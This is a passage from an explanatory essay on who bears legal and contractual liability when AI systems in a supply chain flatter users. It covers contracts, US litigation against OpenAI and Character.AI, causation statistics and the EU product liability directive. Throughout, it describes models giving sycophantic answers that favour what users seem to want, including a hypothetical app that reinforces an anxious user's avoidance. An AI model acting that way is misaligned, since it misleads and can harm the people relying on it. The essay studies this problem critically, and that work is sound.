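Some risks arise only when systems are combined. Cobbe and colleagues point out that a statistical guarantee for one system may not hold once it is connected to others. Suppose the developer finds sycophancy in 5% of answers when the model has no system prompt, and the firm then adds a prompt that asks for encouragement. The 5% figure is accurate for the model without that prompt, but the firm's product may have a different rate. *Position is Power* (2025) notes that each organization in the chain can also add its own prompt but can't see the others'. If the host and the firm both ask for an encouraging tone, neither will know that the model has received the request twice.

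The firm could discover such effects by testing the finished assistant. But Reed and colleagues note that careful monitoring can count against a company, because it produces evidence that the company knew about a problem when it could otherwise have plausibly claimed ignorance. This would be especially awkward for a deployer, which would know about the fault but be unable to retrain the model to fix it.

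Updates can also make the results of a good test out of date. Cobbe and colleagues describe supply chains as constantly changing, partly because developers keep revising software after release. Suppose the firm tests its assistant in March and the developer replaces the model in April without telling anyone. The firm could detect a change by comparing enough answers from each version, but only if it had saved answers from the old model before the developer withdrew it. It would also have to put the same questions to the assistant at regular intervals. If the developer lets customers stay on a fixed version, the firm can put off the problem until the developer retires that version.

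Reed and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI that acts by itself. They think the usual rules about responsibility still work when an AI system only analyses and presents information, because a person makes the final decision. They accept that people may end up approving whatever the system recommends. But flattery is a harder case than they allow for, because it distorts the judgement of the person who is supposed to be the safeguard.

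### "This is not part of the work"

Better information wouldn't help much if the people who receive it think somebody else should act on it. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI, including employees of eight companies, from small start-ups to multinationals, as well as university researchers and open-source contributors. The interviews covered guidelines and checklists meant to get engineers to consider how their systems might cause harm.

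Since the 1970s, programmers have divided large systems into modules so that each person can work on one part without knowing how the others work. Widder and Nafus argue that people who build AI now divide responsibility the same way. Their interviewees consistently acknowledged that AI could cause harm, but nearly always thought preventing it was the job of someone outside their team.

People who made general-purpose tools felt furthest from the consequences. One compared himself to the maker of a pipe-making machine whose customer turns the pipes into gun barrels, and said, "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun." An engineer who built translation demos from other people's components believed "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". But people closer to the client also distanced themselves from the consequences. The technical lead of a virtual-reality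 company was relieved that program managers stood between his engineers and the users. Another interviewee had no time set aside for responsible AI and explained, "This is not part of the work".

Widder and Nafus heard the translation engineer's remarks as statements of fact, not attempts to escape blame. If that is right, appeals to conscience may achieve little, because these engineers already believe they are doing their jobs properly.

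Some interviewees did look beyond their own module. One woman's team had a client who wanted software to track garment workers, and she saw in the videos that the workers worked from six in the morning until nine at night. Nobody on the team wanted the project, so they gave it low priority until the client went away. Others worried about their reputations, or about what to tell friends who asked about their work. Nearly half brought up privacy laws or similar rules. Privacy and some kinds of bias got attention because scandals and laws had made them familiar, and because a team could treat them as separate tasks. Flattery would be harder to treat as a separate task, since it can come from the training, the user's profile and the prompt at once.

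The study can show how such reasoning works but not how common it is. The sample was small, the researchers recruited some people through existing contacts, and they interviewed everyone before ChatGPT existed. Still, the reasoning fits what *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls a "nobody's fault" environment, where records are too poor to show where a failure began and each company can plausibly blame another.

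### What contracts do with the loss

Companies in a supply chain use contracts to settle in advance who will bear a loss. A disclaimer warns customers to check answers because they may be wrong. A liability cap limits how much one company can recover from the other. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other company's losses, for instance if an outsider sues it. A usage policy forbids certain uses and may give the deployer duties, such as telling people they are talking to a machine.

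Suppose the writing-assistant firm pays its developer $50,000 a year, and their contract caps any claim at one year's fees. If universities prove that the assistant's flattery cost them $2 million and recover it from the firm, the firm can recover at most $50,000 from the developer, or 2.5% of the loss, even if the developer's training caused most of the flattery. If the firm has also agreed to indemnify the developer against claims by users, the developer can pass the cost of a student's lawsuit back to the firm. The contract affects which company ends up paying, but it doesn't bind the student, who may have separate rights under consumer or product liability law.

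The cap also affects whether anybody fixes the model. Suppose a fix would cost the developer $200,000. A developer that had to bear the whole $2 million would pay for it. With the cap, the developer saves money by doing nothing unless more than four such customers claim the full $50,000. A popular model may have thousands of deployers, so their claims could far exceed the cost of the fix. But a deployer that never notices the flattery won't make a claim, so the cap is worth more to the developer when the harm is hard to notice.

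Cobbe and colleagues observe that smaller customers get standard-form contracts, though a large bank might negotiate better terms. Indemnities can favour deployers too. In 2023, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI each promised to protect business customers against certain copyright claims over their AI products' output. Customers had good reason to want this protection, because copyright owners often know when they have a grievance and can afford lawyers. Few customers are likely to press for similar protection against claims over flattery while hardly anyone is making such claims.

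Direct users of a chatbot agree to its terms of use, which mostly govern their own behavior. Aaronson and Moreno (2026), in *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?*, compared the websites, terms and technical documents of OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. They also asked an older and a newer model from each company five questions about users' rights and welfare. As of December 2025, none of the four websites identified anyone, from staff to board level, who was accountable for responsible AI.

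Aaronson and Moreno also found that the companies' terms of use were not connected to their technical documents. OpenAI and xAI, for example, discussed sycophancy in technical documents, which few users read. A company can therefore tell specialists that it is working on flattery without promising its users anything.

The chatbots' answers contained more detail about responsibility than the companies' documents. The answer from xAI's Grok 4 listed separate duties for developers, deployers and users. But Aaronson and Moreno warn that chatbots can't reliably describe their makers' practices, and a model-generated list of duties isn't binding. Aaronson and Moreno want governments to require every developer to have a complaints portal and a person responsible for responding. This would help people who use ChatGPT directly more than it would help the student with the writing assistant, who may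 not know which company trained the model.

### When the deployer has to answer

Courts can stop companies from passing a complaint to one another by holding the company that dealt with the customer responsible. A tribunal in British Columbia did this in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to compensate him. Aaronson and Moreno cite the case as a lesson for companies that offer chatbots to customers.

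Reed and colleagues describe a similar defence by the Dutch tax authority, whose automated scoring system had marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this and said that an organization that deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for it.

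This approach greatly helps the person who was harmed. Air Canada's customer did not have to find out who built the chatbot or why it made the mistake. The approach also gives deployers a reason to choose suppliers carefully and test what they buy.

But the customer's claim was unusually easy to prove. The chatbot had made a definite statement, the airline's published policy contradicted it, and the difference between the fares measured the loss. A student whose assistant said an introduction was probably clear enough has no such evidence. The *Moffatt* decision makes it harder for a deployer to blame its chatbot, but it doesn't help anyone detect flattery.

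Holding only the deployer responsible can also be unfair. In *What's my role?*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) use the term "liability sink" for a human operator who takes the blame for a machine's outputs without having created them or perhaps even understood them. They are writing about safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars, but a small firm whose claim against its developer is capped could be in much the same position. Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated firm mainly responsible, but would also hold suppliers to account according to what they contributed, knew and could have prevented.

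### How a weak rule can backfire

A rule that applies only to deployers can even make products worse. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows this with a model from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In the simplest version, a developer raises a product's safety from zero to some level, and a deployer (called a "domain specialist" in the paper) then decides how much to add. Each pays the square of its own improvement, so an improvement twice as large costs four times as much. The finished product earns revenue equal to its total safety.

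Suppose the two companies split the revenue evenly. If the developer adds $a$ and the deployer adds $b$, their profits are

$$\text{developer: } \tfrac{1}{2}(a+b) - a^2 \qquad\qquad \text{deployer: } \tfrac{1}{2}(a+b) - b^2$$

With no rule, each company does best by adding 0.25. The product reaches a safety level of 0.5, and each company earns 0.25 in revenue, pays about 0.06 and keeps about 0.19.

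Now suppose a regulator requires the deployer to bring the product's safety up to at least 0.4, which is below its current 0.5. The developer can then add nothing, because it knows that the deployer must supply the whole 0.4. Safety therefore falls to 0.4. The developer's profit rises to 0.20, while the deployer pays 0.16 and keeps only 0.04, which is still better than leaving the market.

The same formulas give the results of other rules:

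| Rule | Developer adds | Deployer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Deployer must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Deployer must reach 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and deployer 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

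If the companies split revenue evenly, any safety requirement between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the deployer reduces safety. A strict requirement increases safety, but the developer then does just enough to keep the deployer in business and takes all the profit. The companies might also renegotiate their shares once they know the rule. In an example of this from Laufer and colleagues, with a requirement of 0.49, the developer adds 0.245, almost as much as before, but takes 88% of the revenue, and safety still falls to 0.49. They also prove that under any fixed split that gives both companies some revenue, some weak rule for deployers will reduce safety.

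Both companies earn more under the last rule in the table than under no rule, but an informal agreement would not achieve the same result. Once the developer had added its 0.5, the deployer could add 0.25 instead of the promised 0.5. Its profit would rise from 0.25 to 0.31, and the developer's would fall to 0.13. A developer that expects this won't add 0.5. A rule that binds both companies prevents the deployer from adding less than it promised, which Laufer and colleagues suggest may be one reason some companies call for regulation. A contract could do the same if a court could measure safety and enforce the promise.

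These results depend on the strong assumptions that safety is a single number everyone can observe, that the developer moves first and knows the rule, that the regulator enforces it perfectly, and that a safer product earns more. The last is doubtful for flattery, because people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred the flattering replies. If honesty brought in no extra revenue, neither company in the model would invest in it voluntarily. Even a weak rule for deployers would then be an improvement, because there would be no voluntary effort for it to displace.

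In practice, developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI already do some work to reduce flattery, so a lenient rule for deployers alone could give them a reason to do less. Deployers might also be unable to make up for that. In the theoretical model, a deployer can reach any level of safety if it spends enough, but the writing-assistant firm can mostly just rewrite its system prompt. Even the AI model that Naveed and Fain told to put accuracy first still sided with the user more than half the time. A firm that had to do better would need a different AI model or help from the developer.

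## Whom can an injured user sue in the United States?

An injured user can sue the company that sold the product, the company that trained its model, and any other company that contributed to the harm. For most kinds of claim, the user must show what each company did wrong and how that caused the injury. The leading cases concern deaths, mental breakdowns and dangerous advice, not milder problems such as an overgenerous assessment of a student's paper.

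### Four kinds of claim

To win a negligence claim, the user must prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused an injury for which courts award compensation. A missing test or an ignored warning can be evidence of carelessness, so someone harmed by OpenAI's April 2025 update could use the company's account of it. The company can reply that nobody could have foreseen the injury, as OpenAI did in a suit over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company said it had no way of knowing the shooter's plans and no duty to give a warning that might have stopped the attack.

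A design defect is a flaw in a product's design rather than in how one copy was made. A company can be liable for one even if it was careful. In California, a claimant can show either that the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect or that its design caused their injury. In the second case, the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This would help a user of a flattering chatbot, because the company has most of the test results. Many other states expect the claimant to show that a safer design was feasible.

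Sycophancy is a defect that an outsider can demonstrate. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Agree* proposes comparing a model's answers when only the user's apparent wishes change, as Sharma and colleagues did. A second test changes a fact that should matter and checks that the answer changes too. A model that disagrees with everyone would fail this second test. These tests can show that a model favours answers its users seem to want, but a claimant would still have to prove that this tendency caused an injury.

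To win a failure-to-warn claim, a user must show that the company knew or should have known about the risk, that ordinary users would not recognize it, and that an adequate warning would have made a difference. Many chatbots display a notice that they make mistakes, but not that the mistakes tend to favour the user's side. A company might argue that a better notice would have been useless, since knowing about flattery only partly protected even the perfect reasoners that Chandra and colleagues simulated. That argument is risky for the company, because if warnings don't work, it has more reason to change the design.

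Consumer protection statutes prohibit deceptive and unfair business practices. To prove deception, a claimant usually has to show a misleading statement or omission that would matter to a reasonable consumer. A state attorney general can bring such a case without finding an injured individual, but a private claimant generally has to show that they lost money or property.

Negligence and product claims mainly compensate people for injuries to their bodies or property. Courts usually reject these claims when the only loss is financial, and they restrict claims for distress alone. A student who missed a publication because an assistant flattered them might therefore lose the case even if they could prove exactly what happened.

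### The leading cases

| Case | Defendants | What the claimants allege | Decisions and status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Character Technologies, its two founders, Google | A dangerous chatbot app contributed to a 14-year-old's death | A federal judge let most claims proceed in May 2025; the parties settled in January 2026 |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | OpenAI and Sam Altman | ChatGPT's defective design contributed to a 16-year-old's death | Pending in San Francisco, in a coordinated group of suits |
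| Florida's suit | OpenAI and Altman | OpenAI sold a dangerous product and misled people about its safety | Pending in state court, after a federal judge sent it back |
| Eight state suits | OpenAI | OpenAI made unfounded safety claims and misused children's data | Filed on October 14, 2026, and pending separately |

The *Garcia* decision came early in the case, when a judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true and asks whether they would justify a legal claim. The judge allowed the family to try to prove its case but did not decide whether Character Technologies or Google had done anything wrong. The case settled before a jury heard the evidence.

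In *Raine*, the parents' *First Amended Complaint* combines all four kinds of claim. OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT had not caused the teenager's death. It argued that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had been at risk for years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

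California has since grouped *Raine* with similar suits under the name *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), so that one judge can deal with the questions they share. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counted 12 cases when the court coordinated them in February. By December 1 there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) notes that Microsoft is also a defendant.

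Florida's suit comes closer to subtle distortion. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI's advertisements presented ChatGPT as trustworthy without disclosing that it can be wrong. It also alleges that users have lost critical thinking skills and that the memory feature reinforces whatever they reveal about themselves. OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT* lists ten counts, including negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation, public nuisance and violations of the state's consumer statute.

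OpenAI moved the case to federal court in July, arguing that it raised questions of federal law, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). In September, the federal judge decided that the court lacked jurisdiction and sent the case back to state court, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). The judge did not rule on whether Florida's claims are valid.

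The eight later suits come from Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states filed separately but coordinated their complaints, sharing lawyers and long identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. They also cite sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulated users to increase engagement and make them dependent. Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* adds that Iowa is relying on its Consumer Fraud Act, while Arizona challenges ChatGPT's design as well as its marketing.

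Flattery is only one part of these complaints, and most of the harms they describe are severe. If the states win, it may be because of dangerous medical advice or encouragement of violence. A win on those grounds would do little to settle whether a company is liable for a chatbot that only overpraises users' essays.

### Is a chatbot a product?

OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. Someone injured by a service can still sue for negligence, but usually can't claim strict product liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. The families in San Francisco reply that the company made deliberate design choices and should be liable for them as a manufacturer would be.

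The judge in *Garcia* treated the Character.AI app as a product for claims arising from its design, but not for claims arising from ideas or expression within it. In the federal litigation over young people's use of social media, another judge had already examined features such as parental controls one by one instead of classifying a whole platform.

Flattery is harder to classify because it comes from a model's training but reaches the user as words. A developer could cite *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which two people became seriously ill after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the book's ideas and expression were not a product for purposes of strict liability. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products and which it compared to a compass.

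The mushroom guide contained specific statements about specific mushrooms. A flattering model repeats the same kind of error across millions of essays, quarrels and business plans that nobody at the company has read. This seems more like a fault in a compass than a mistake in a book, especially if a test shows that the model's answer changes with the user's hopes while the facts stay the same. None of the leading cases has settled which comparison applies.

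### Speech and Section 230

Even if a chatbot is a product, its developer may argue that the First Amendment protects what the chatbot writes. The amendment limits liability for much speech, including much that is false or hurtful. Companies also say users have a right to receive a chatbot's answers. Families who sue respond that they are challenging the product's design, and that a program has no message of its own.

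Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports that the judge in *Garcia* declined to rule on whether the chatbot's outputs are speech. She was not prepared to accept the First Amendment defence at that stage, but could have returned to it if the parties had not settled. People often overstate the ruling. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that helped bring the case, for example, summarizes it as a finding that the outputs are not protected speech. The defence has come up again in the Florida State University case, where a victim's widow told the court in October 2026 that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

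OpenAI has also invoked Section 230 in *Raine*, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Disputes Liability in Teen Suicide Case*. This 1996 federal law prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. Under it, a person insulted in a forum post can usually sue its writer but not the forum. The protection doesn't cover content that the service helped to create or develop.

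In most conversations, the model composes sentences that no outsider wrote, which weakens any defence a developer could make that its model only recombines what people wrote in the training data and the prompt. The defence looks particularly weak for sycophancy. If two students submit the same draft and the model praises it only for the one who hints that they want praise, the developer can't attribute the difference to a website that the model learned from. The student supplied the hint, but the developer trained the model to respond to it. The developer would have a better argument if the model had quoted somebody else's false statement.

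Neither defence would help much against a claim about the company's advertising, because advertisements are the company's own content and the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial advertising. This gives a state one reason to concentrate on what OpenAI told the public about ChatGPT.

### When several companies share the blame

OpenAI both trains and runs ChatGPT, so most of the current plaintiffs don't have to work out which company in a supply chain harmed them, but the student with the writing assistant does. *Garcia* offers the student some help because the family also sued Google, which did not run the chatbot app. Tech Justice Law reports that Google remained a defendant because the family had sufficiently alleged that Google gave Character.AI significant help and knew of the dangers. The judge also allowed a product claim that treated Google's technology as a component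 of the app.

A component's maker is generally liable if the component was itself defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into a product that became defective as a result. The student could therefore sue the developer if its model flattered people before anyone else changed it. If the flattery appeared only after the platform added a profile and the deployer added a prompt, the student would need to show that the developer had taken a substantial part in combining them with the model. A developer that only sells thousands of firms access to its model could often deny this.

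In California, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law, known as AB 316, has been in force since January 2026. It would rule out an argument like Air Canada's, that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and blame each other. The developer of the writing assistant, for example, could argue that the deployer's prompt caused the harm.

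American tort law also has an answer for the three companies whose tilts of 4, 3 and 3 together exceeded the harmful level of 5. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the law that courts often follow, describes a nearly identical case. Three people carelessly lean on a parked car, which rolls over the edge of a mountain. Any two of them would have been enough to move it, so it would have rolled even without any one of them. The *Restatement* counts all three as causes. Under that rule, none of the companies could escape liability by pointing out that the other two would have done the harm anyway.

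The claimant would have to prove that the companies were pushing in the same direction, which requires access to the profile, the prompt and the training. The *Restatement* also excuses a party whose contribution was trivial compared with the others. A company responsible for a tilt of 0.1 would probably escape liability. If a hundred companies each added 0.1, that exception could become important.

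Juries can also divide fault without an exact measure of it. Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) reports that in March 2026, juries in New Mexico and California found social media companies liable for harm to young users. The California jury, in Los Angeles, assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. The jurors chose these numbers even though philosophers dispute what a "larger contribution" means. But Meta and YouTube ran separate apps, so the jurors could compare what each company had done. A jury in the writing-assistant case would have to divide responsibility for a single answer.

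The division of fault affects how much the student can collect from each company. Under joint and several liability, an injured person can claim the whole loss from any one of the responsible parties. California generally applies this rule to financial losses but makes each defendant pay only its own share of damages for suffering. Suppose the student somehow overcame the limits on such claims and won $60,000 for lost income and $40,000 for distress, and the jury assigned 30% of the fault to the deployer. If only the deployer could pay, the student would receive the full $60,000 plus 30% of the $40,000, or $72,000. The deployer could then ask the developer and the platform to contribute, but its contracts might limit what it could recover from them.

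### Why slight harms fail

A court needs to divide fault only once a claimant has shown that somebody's flattery caused the injury. In a civil case, the claimant normally has to show that this is more likely than not, meaning a probability above 50%. A small increase in a common risk will almost never meet that standard, however many people it affects.

Suppose a million students use a chatbot and 1% of them, or 10,000, would drop out of a course in a given year even if it never flattered anyone. Flattery multiplies each student's risk by 1.2, a number that epidemiologists call the relative risk, or $RR$. Now 12,000 drop out, and flattery is responsible for 2,000 of them. But nobody can tell which 2,000. The probability that flattery caused any particular student to drop out is

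$$\frac{12{,}000 - 10{,}000}{12{,}000} = 1 - \frac{1}{RR} = 1 - \frac{1}{1.2} \approx 17\%$$

All 12,000 students would lose if they sued with only this evidence, including the 2,000 whom flattery had actually harmed.

| Relative risk | Additional cases per million users | Probability that flattery caused a given case |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 500 | 5% |
| 1.2 | 2,000 | 17% |
| 1.5 | 5,000 | 33% |
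| 2 | 10,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 20,000 | 67% |

A claimant who relies on statistics alone therefore needs a relative risk above 2. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a federal appeals court applied this reasoning to families who blamed birth defects on Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, and required them to show that the drug had more than doubled the risk. The Japanese courts that Beck admired gave more weight to correlations.

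The formula assumes that the risk estimate is right and applies to the claimant, and that flattery only adds cases, without preventing any or bringing forward ones that would have happened later. Suppose flattery made 3,000 students drop out but encouraged 1,000 others to stay. There would still be 12,000 cases and a relative risk of 1.2, but flattery would have caused 3,000 of the cases, or 25%. The true probability can be higher than the formula's result because the relative risk reflects only the net increase in dropouts.

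Evidence about the individual can also change the answer. If students who used the chatbot for hours every day had three times the usual risk, one of them could claim a 67% probability that the chatbot was the cause. A transcript in which the chatbot repeatedly told a student to leave the course would be stronger evidence. Cases about severe harm have better prospects because they can draw on this kind of evidence. The families suing OpenAI have long conversations to show a jury, and can argue about what ChatGPT wrote to one person without first proving how it affects users in general. OpenAI can still contest causation, as it has in *Raine*.

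The student with the writing assistant has no such transcript, only a polite reply that the introduction is probably clear enough. In the earlier example, the assistant assessed a million drafts and caused 1,000 avoidable rejections. If conferences accept a quarter of papers, about 750,000 of those drafts are rejected, so the chance that flattery caused any one rejection is about 1 in 750. The effect of 0.05 standard deviations on people's willingness to admit fault gives a chance of about 10%, which is also far too low.

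The rule can leave a company with almost no reason to correct a slight harm. If dropping out costs each student $5,000, the 2,000 additional cases cost $10 million, and the company pays nothing. When the relative risk rises just above 2, the company could instead pay for more harm than it caused. At 2.1, flattery causes 11,000 of the 21,000 cases. If every affected student sued and won, the company would pay $105 million for $55 million of harm. Under proportional liability, it would pay claimants in proportion to the probability that flattery caused their harm, but American courts rarely allow this.

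In practice, few of the 21,000 would sue. A claim for $5,000 would not cover the cost of one expert witness, and most students would never suspect the chatbot. They could try to share the costs in a class action, but if they sought compensation for dropping out, the company would argue that they had done so for different reasons.

### What a state does not have to prove

A consumer protection case can avoid the 17% problem because it concerns the company's conduct towards the public. Suppose a company advertises its assistant as an honest judge of writing, but tests show that it gives more favorable assessments whenever a student hints at wanting praise. A state could use those tests to argue that the advertisement is deceptive, without finding anyone who dropped out or had a paper rejected because of the assistant's answers.

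The New Mexico verdict against Meta shows that such a case can succeed on a large scale. The state sued under its Unfair Practices Act, and the jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties without having to calculate how much Meta's conduct had increased the risk to each child. Other states noticed that consumer law could also work against chatbots. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a complaint by Kentucky whose legal theories other states could adapt under their own consumer and privacy statutes.

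A group of states brought a similar case against Meta in federal court, alleging that it had intentionally designed its products to be addictive. The judge mostly refused to decide the case without a trial and scheduled one for August 2026, according to Law360's *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial*. Meta settled that month. Bernard and Hendrix call the settlement a landmark and note that many of the new allegations against OpenAI echo those Meta had just settled. Meta's settlement doesn't bind OpenAI, but OpenAI can see that the states got a similar case close to trial.

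Public bodies lack the same advantage when they sue under ordinary tort law. In November 2026, a California appeals court agreed with a lower court that four school districts could not pursue negligence and nuisance claims over social media's effects on children's mental health, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. A university that blamed a chatbot for its students' declining skills might meet the same resistance, although it could have a separate contract claim against a company that sold it the software.

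A consumer case still requires a deceptive or unfair practice. It is harder to accuse a company of breaking a promise if it never promised honesty, and courts may dismiss words such as "helpful" as ordinary sales talk. The state can instead argue that the company hid something important, but it must then show that reasonable consumers would have cared. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred flattering answers. A company could therefore argue that flattery made its product more attractive. The state could reply that many participants thought those answers were objective, and that people may like a reply because they don't know it is flattery.

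Paying users can also claim that the product was worth less than the company promised. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), California's supreme court allowed shoppers to sue over locks falsely labelled "Made in U.S.A." because they said they would not have bought them otherwise. They did not need to show that the locks were defective. If a million subscribers each paid $240 a year for an assistant that was worth 5% less because of undisclosed flattery, they could claim $12 each, or $12 million together. They would have to prove the 5% figure, and people who use a chatbot for free have no payment to recover.

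In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the national ban on deceptive practices, proposed a policy statement on AI systems that may give users and states a further argument. As a Stanford Law School post describes it, a company may deceive consumers if it steers a model towards objectives other than the ones they asked for and doesn't tell them. This could cover a student who asks for a frank assessment and gets an answer designed to keep them coming back. The post applies this reasoning to a lawsuit in which an insurer accuses OpenAI of giving unlicensed legal advice.

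But the FTC was acting under an executive order to address state laws that might require companies to alter accurate outputs, and its proposal mainly targets liability rules that it believes pressure developers to do so. The proposal does not mention sycophancy or engagement. A developer could even use it against a state by arguing that a flattering answer was accurate and that the state was trying to make the company change it. This argument would be easiest to make when the answer contained only true facts, selected to favour the user.

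Stanford Law School acknowledges that it is inferring that the proposal applies to a model trained for engagement. Someone relying on the proposal would still need to prove a misleading statement or omission that mattered to a reasonable consumer. Even with that proof, an injured student could not sue under the federal ban, because only the FTC can enforce it. The student would first have to notice the assistant's flattery, then complain to the FTC or use state law.

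## What does the new European product liability law change?

People in the European Union will soon find it easier to sue the makers of AI systems, but only over harm to their health, property or data. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985, under which it was disputed whether software was a product. Like those rules, it makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were careful.

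The directive covers products that companies first put on the EU market on or after December 9, 2026. The original text had "after 9 December", while the old rules cover only products released before that date, so neither law would have covered a product released on the 9th. A correction in May 2026 closed the gap.

### A claim against a wellness app

Suppose a German firm releases a wellness app for anxious people in January 2027. It runs on a general model that the firm rents from an American developer. One user has a diagnosed anxiety disorder and often asks the app whether she should skip something that frightens her, such as a train journey or a meeting. The app gives the answer her messages suggest she wants, which is that staying at home would be wise. Each reply sounds kind, but avoiding feared situations tends to keep anxiety going. After eight months, her psychiatrist records that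 the disorder has become much worse. She has lost €9,000 in income and spent €3,000 on treatment, and she wants €8,000 for her suffering.

She can easily show that the app is a product, because software counts as one even if it runs in the cloud and is free to use. But the firm might reply that she is complaining about the app's words, and the directive does not treat information as a product. The recitals, the explanatory notes before the articles, list e-books and media files as examples of information. The EU's Court of Justice made a similar distinction under the old rules in 2021, when it held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product even though it had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The user could answer that her complaint is about how the program behaves with everyone who hints at what they want, which is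 the argument that chatbots are more like a faulty compass than a mistaken book. No court has yet applied the new directive to a chatbot's answers.

Next, she must show that the app lacked the safety the public is entitled to expect. Courts consider how people will foreseeably use a product and what its intended users need, so an app for anxious people has to be safe for them. A notice that the app is not a therapist would not be enough, because a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The firm also couldn't avoid liability by calling the behaviour unpredictable, because a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm it causes. The responsibility gap that Matthias saw in learning machines therefore hardly arises here.

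This standard concerns safety rather than quality, so a writing assistant that overpraises essays may give poor feedback without being unsafe. A later, less flattering version doesn't by itself prove that the earlier one was defective.

### Getting the evidence

The user has her diagnosis, her saved chats and perhaps a simple test showing that the app's advice changes with what she seems to want. If these make her claim plausible, the court must order the companies she is suing to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. She could ask for test results, system prompts and records of model updates. The companies may have to compile new documents so that she can understand the material. The directive leaves it to national law whether anyone outside the lawsuit must disclose evidence. She therefore has good reason to sue the developer as well as the firm, which may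 never have seen the developer's tests.

A claimant still has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but the court will presume some of these in certain circumstances.

| Circumstances | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose evidence as required | Defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such damage | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage | Defect |
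| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causation |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or a causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both |

Companies can rebut all of these presumptions. The last row is probably the most useful to her, because flattery is not an obvious malfunction like an exploding bottle. She would not have to explain how the model works in order to show that proof is too difficult.

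How much this helps depends on the country. German judges normally have to be convinced of a fact, so having to show only that it is likely makes a claim much easier to prove. Irish courts already decide civil cases on what is more likely than not. The directive gives no percentage for "likely", but it would be hard to stretch the word to cover 17%, which is the chance that flattery caused a given user's problem if it makes the problem 1.2 times as common. The user therefore needs evidence about herself, such as chats in which the app advised her to stay at home and psychiatric notes from the same weeks. The firm could point to a divorce or a stressful job as the more likely cause.

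Because the directive gives claimants some access to companies' records and eases their burden of proof, cases like this one will partly test Beck's theory.

### What she can recover, and from whom

The directive covers medically recognized damage to psychological health. According to the recitals, a medical professional must certify the damage, and it must affect the person's general health and be serious enough that it could require treatment. An earlier diagnosis may help the user, because her records show her condition before and after she used the app. She can recover lost income and treatment costs, but national law determines whether she can also recover the €8,000 for suffering.

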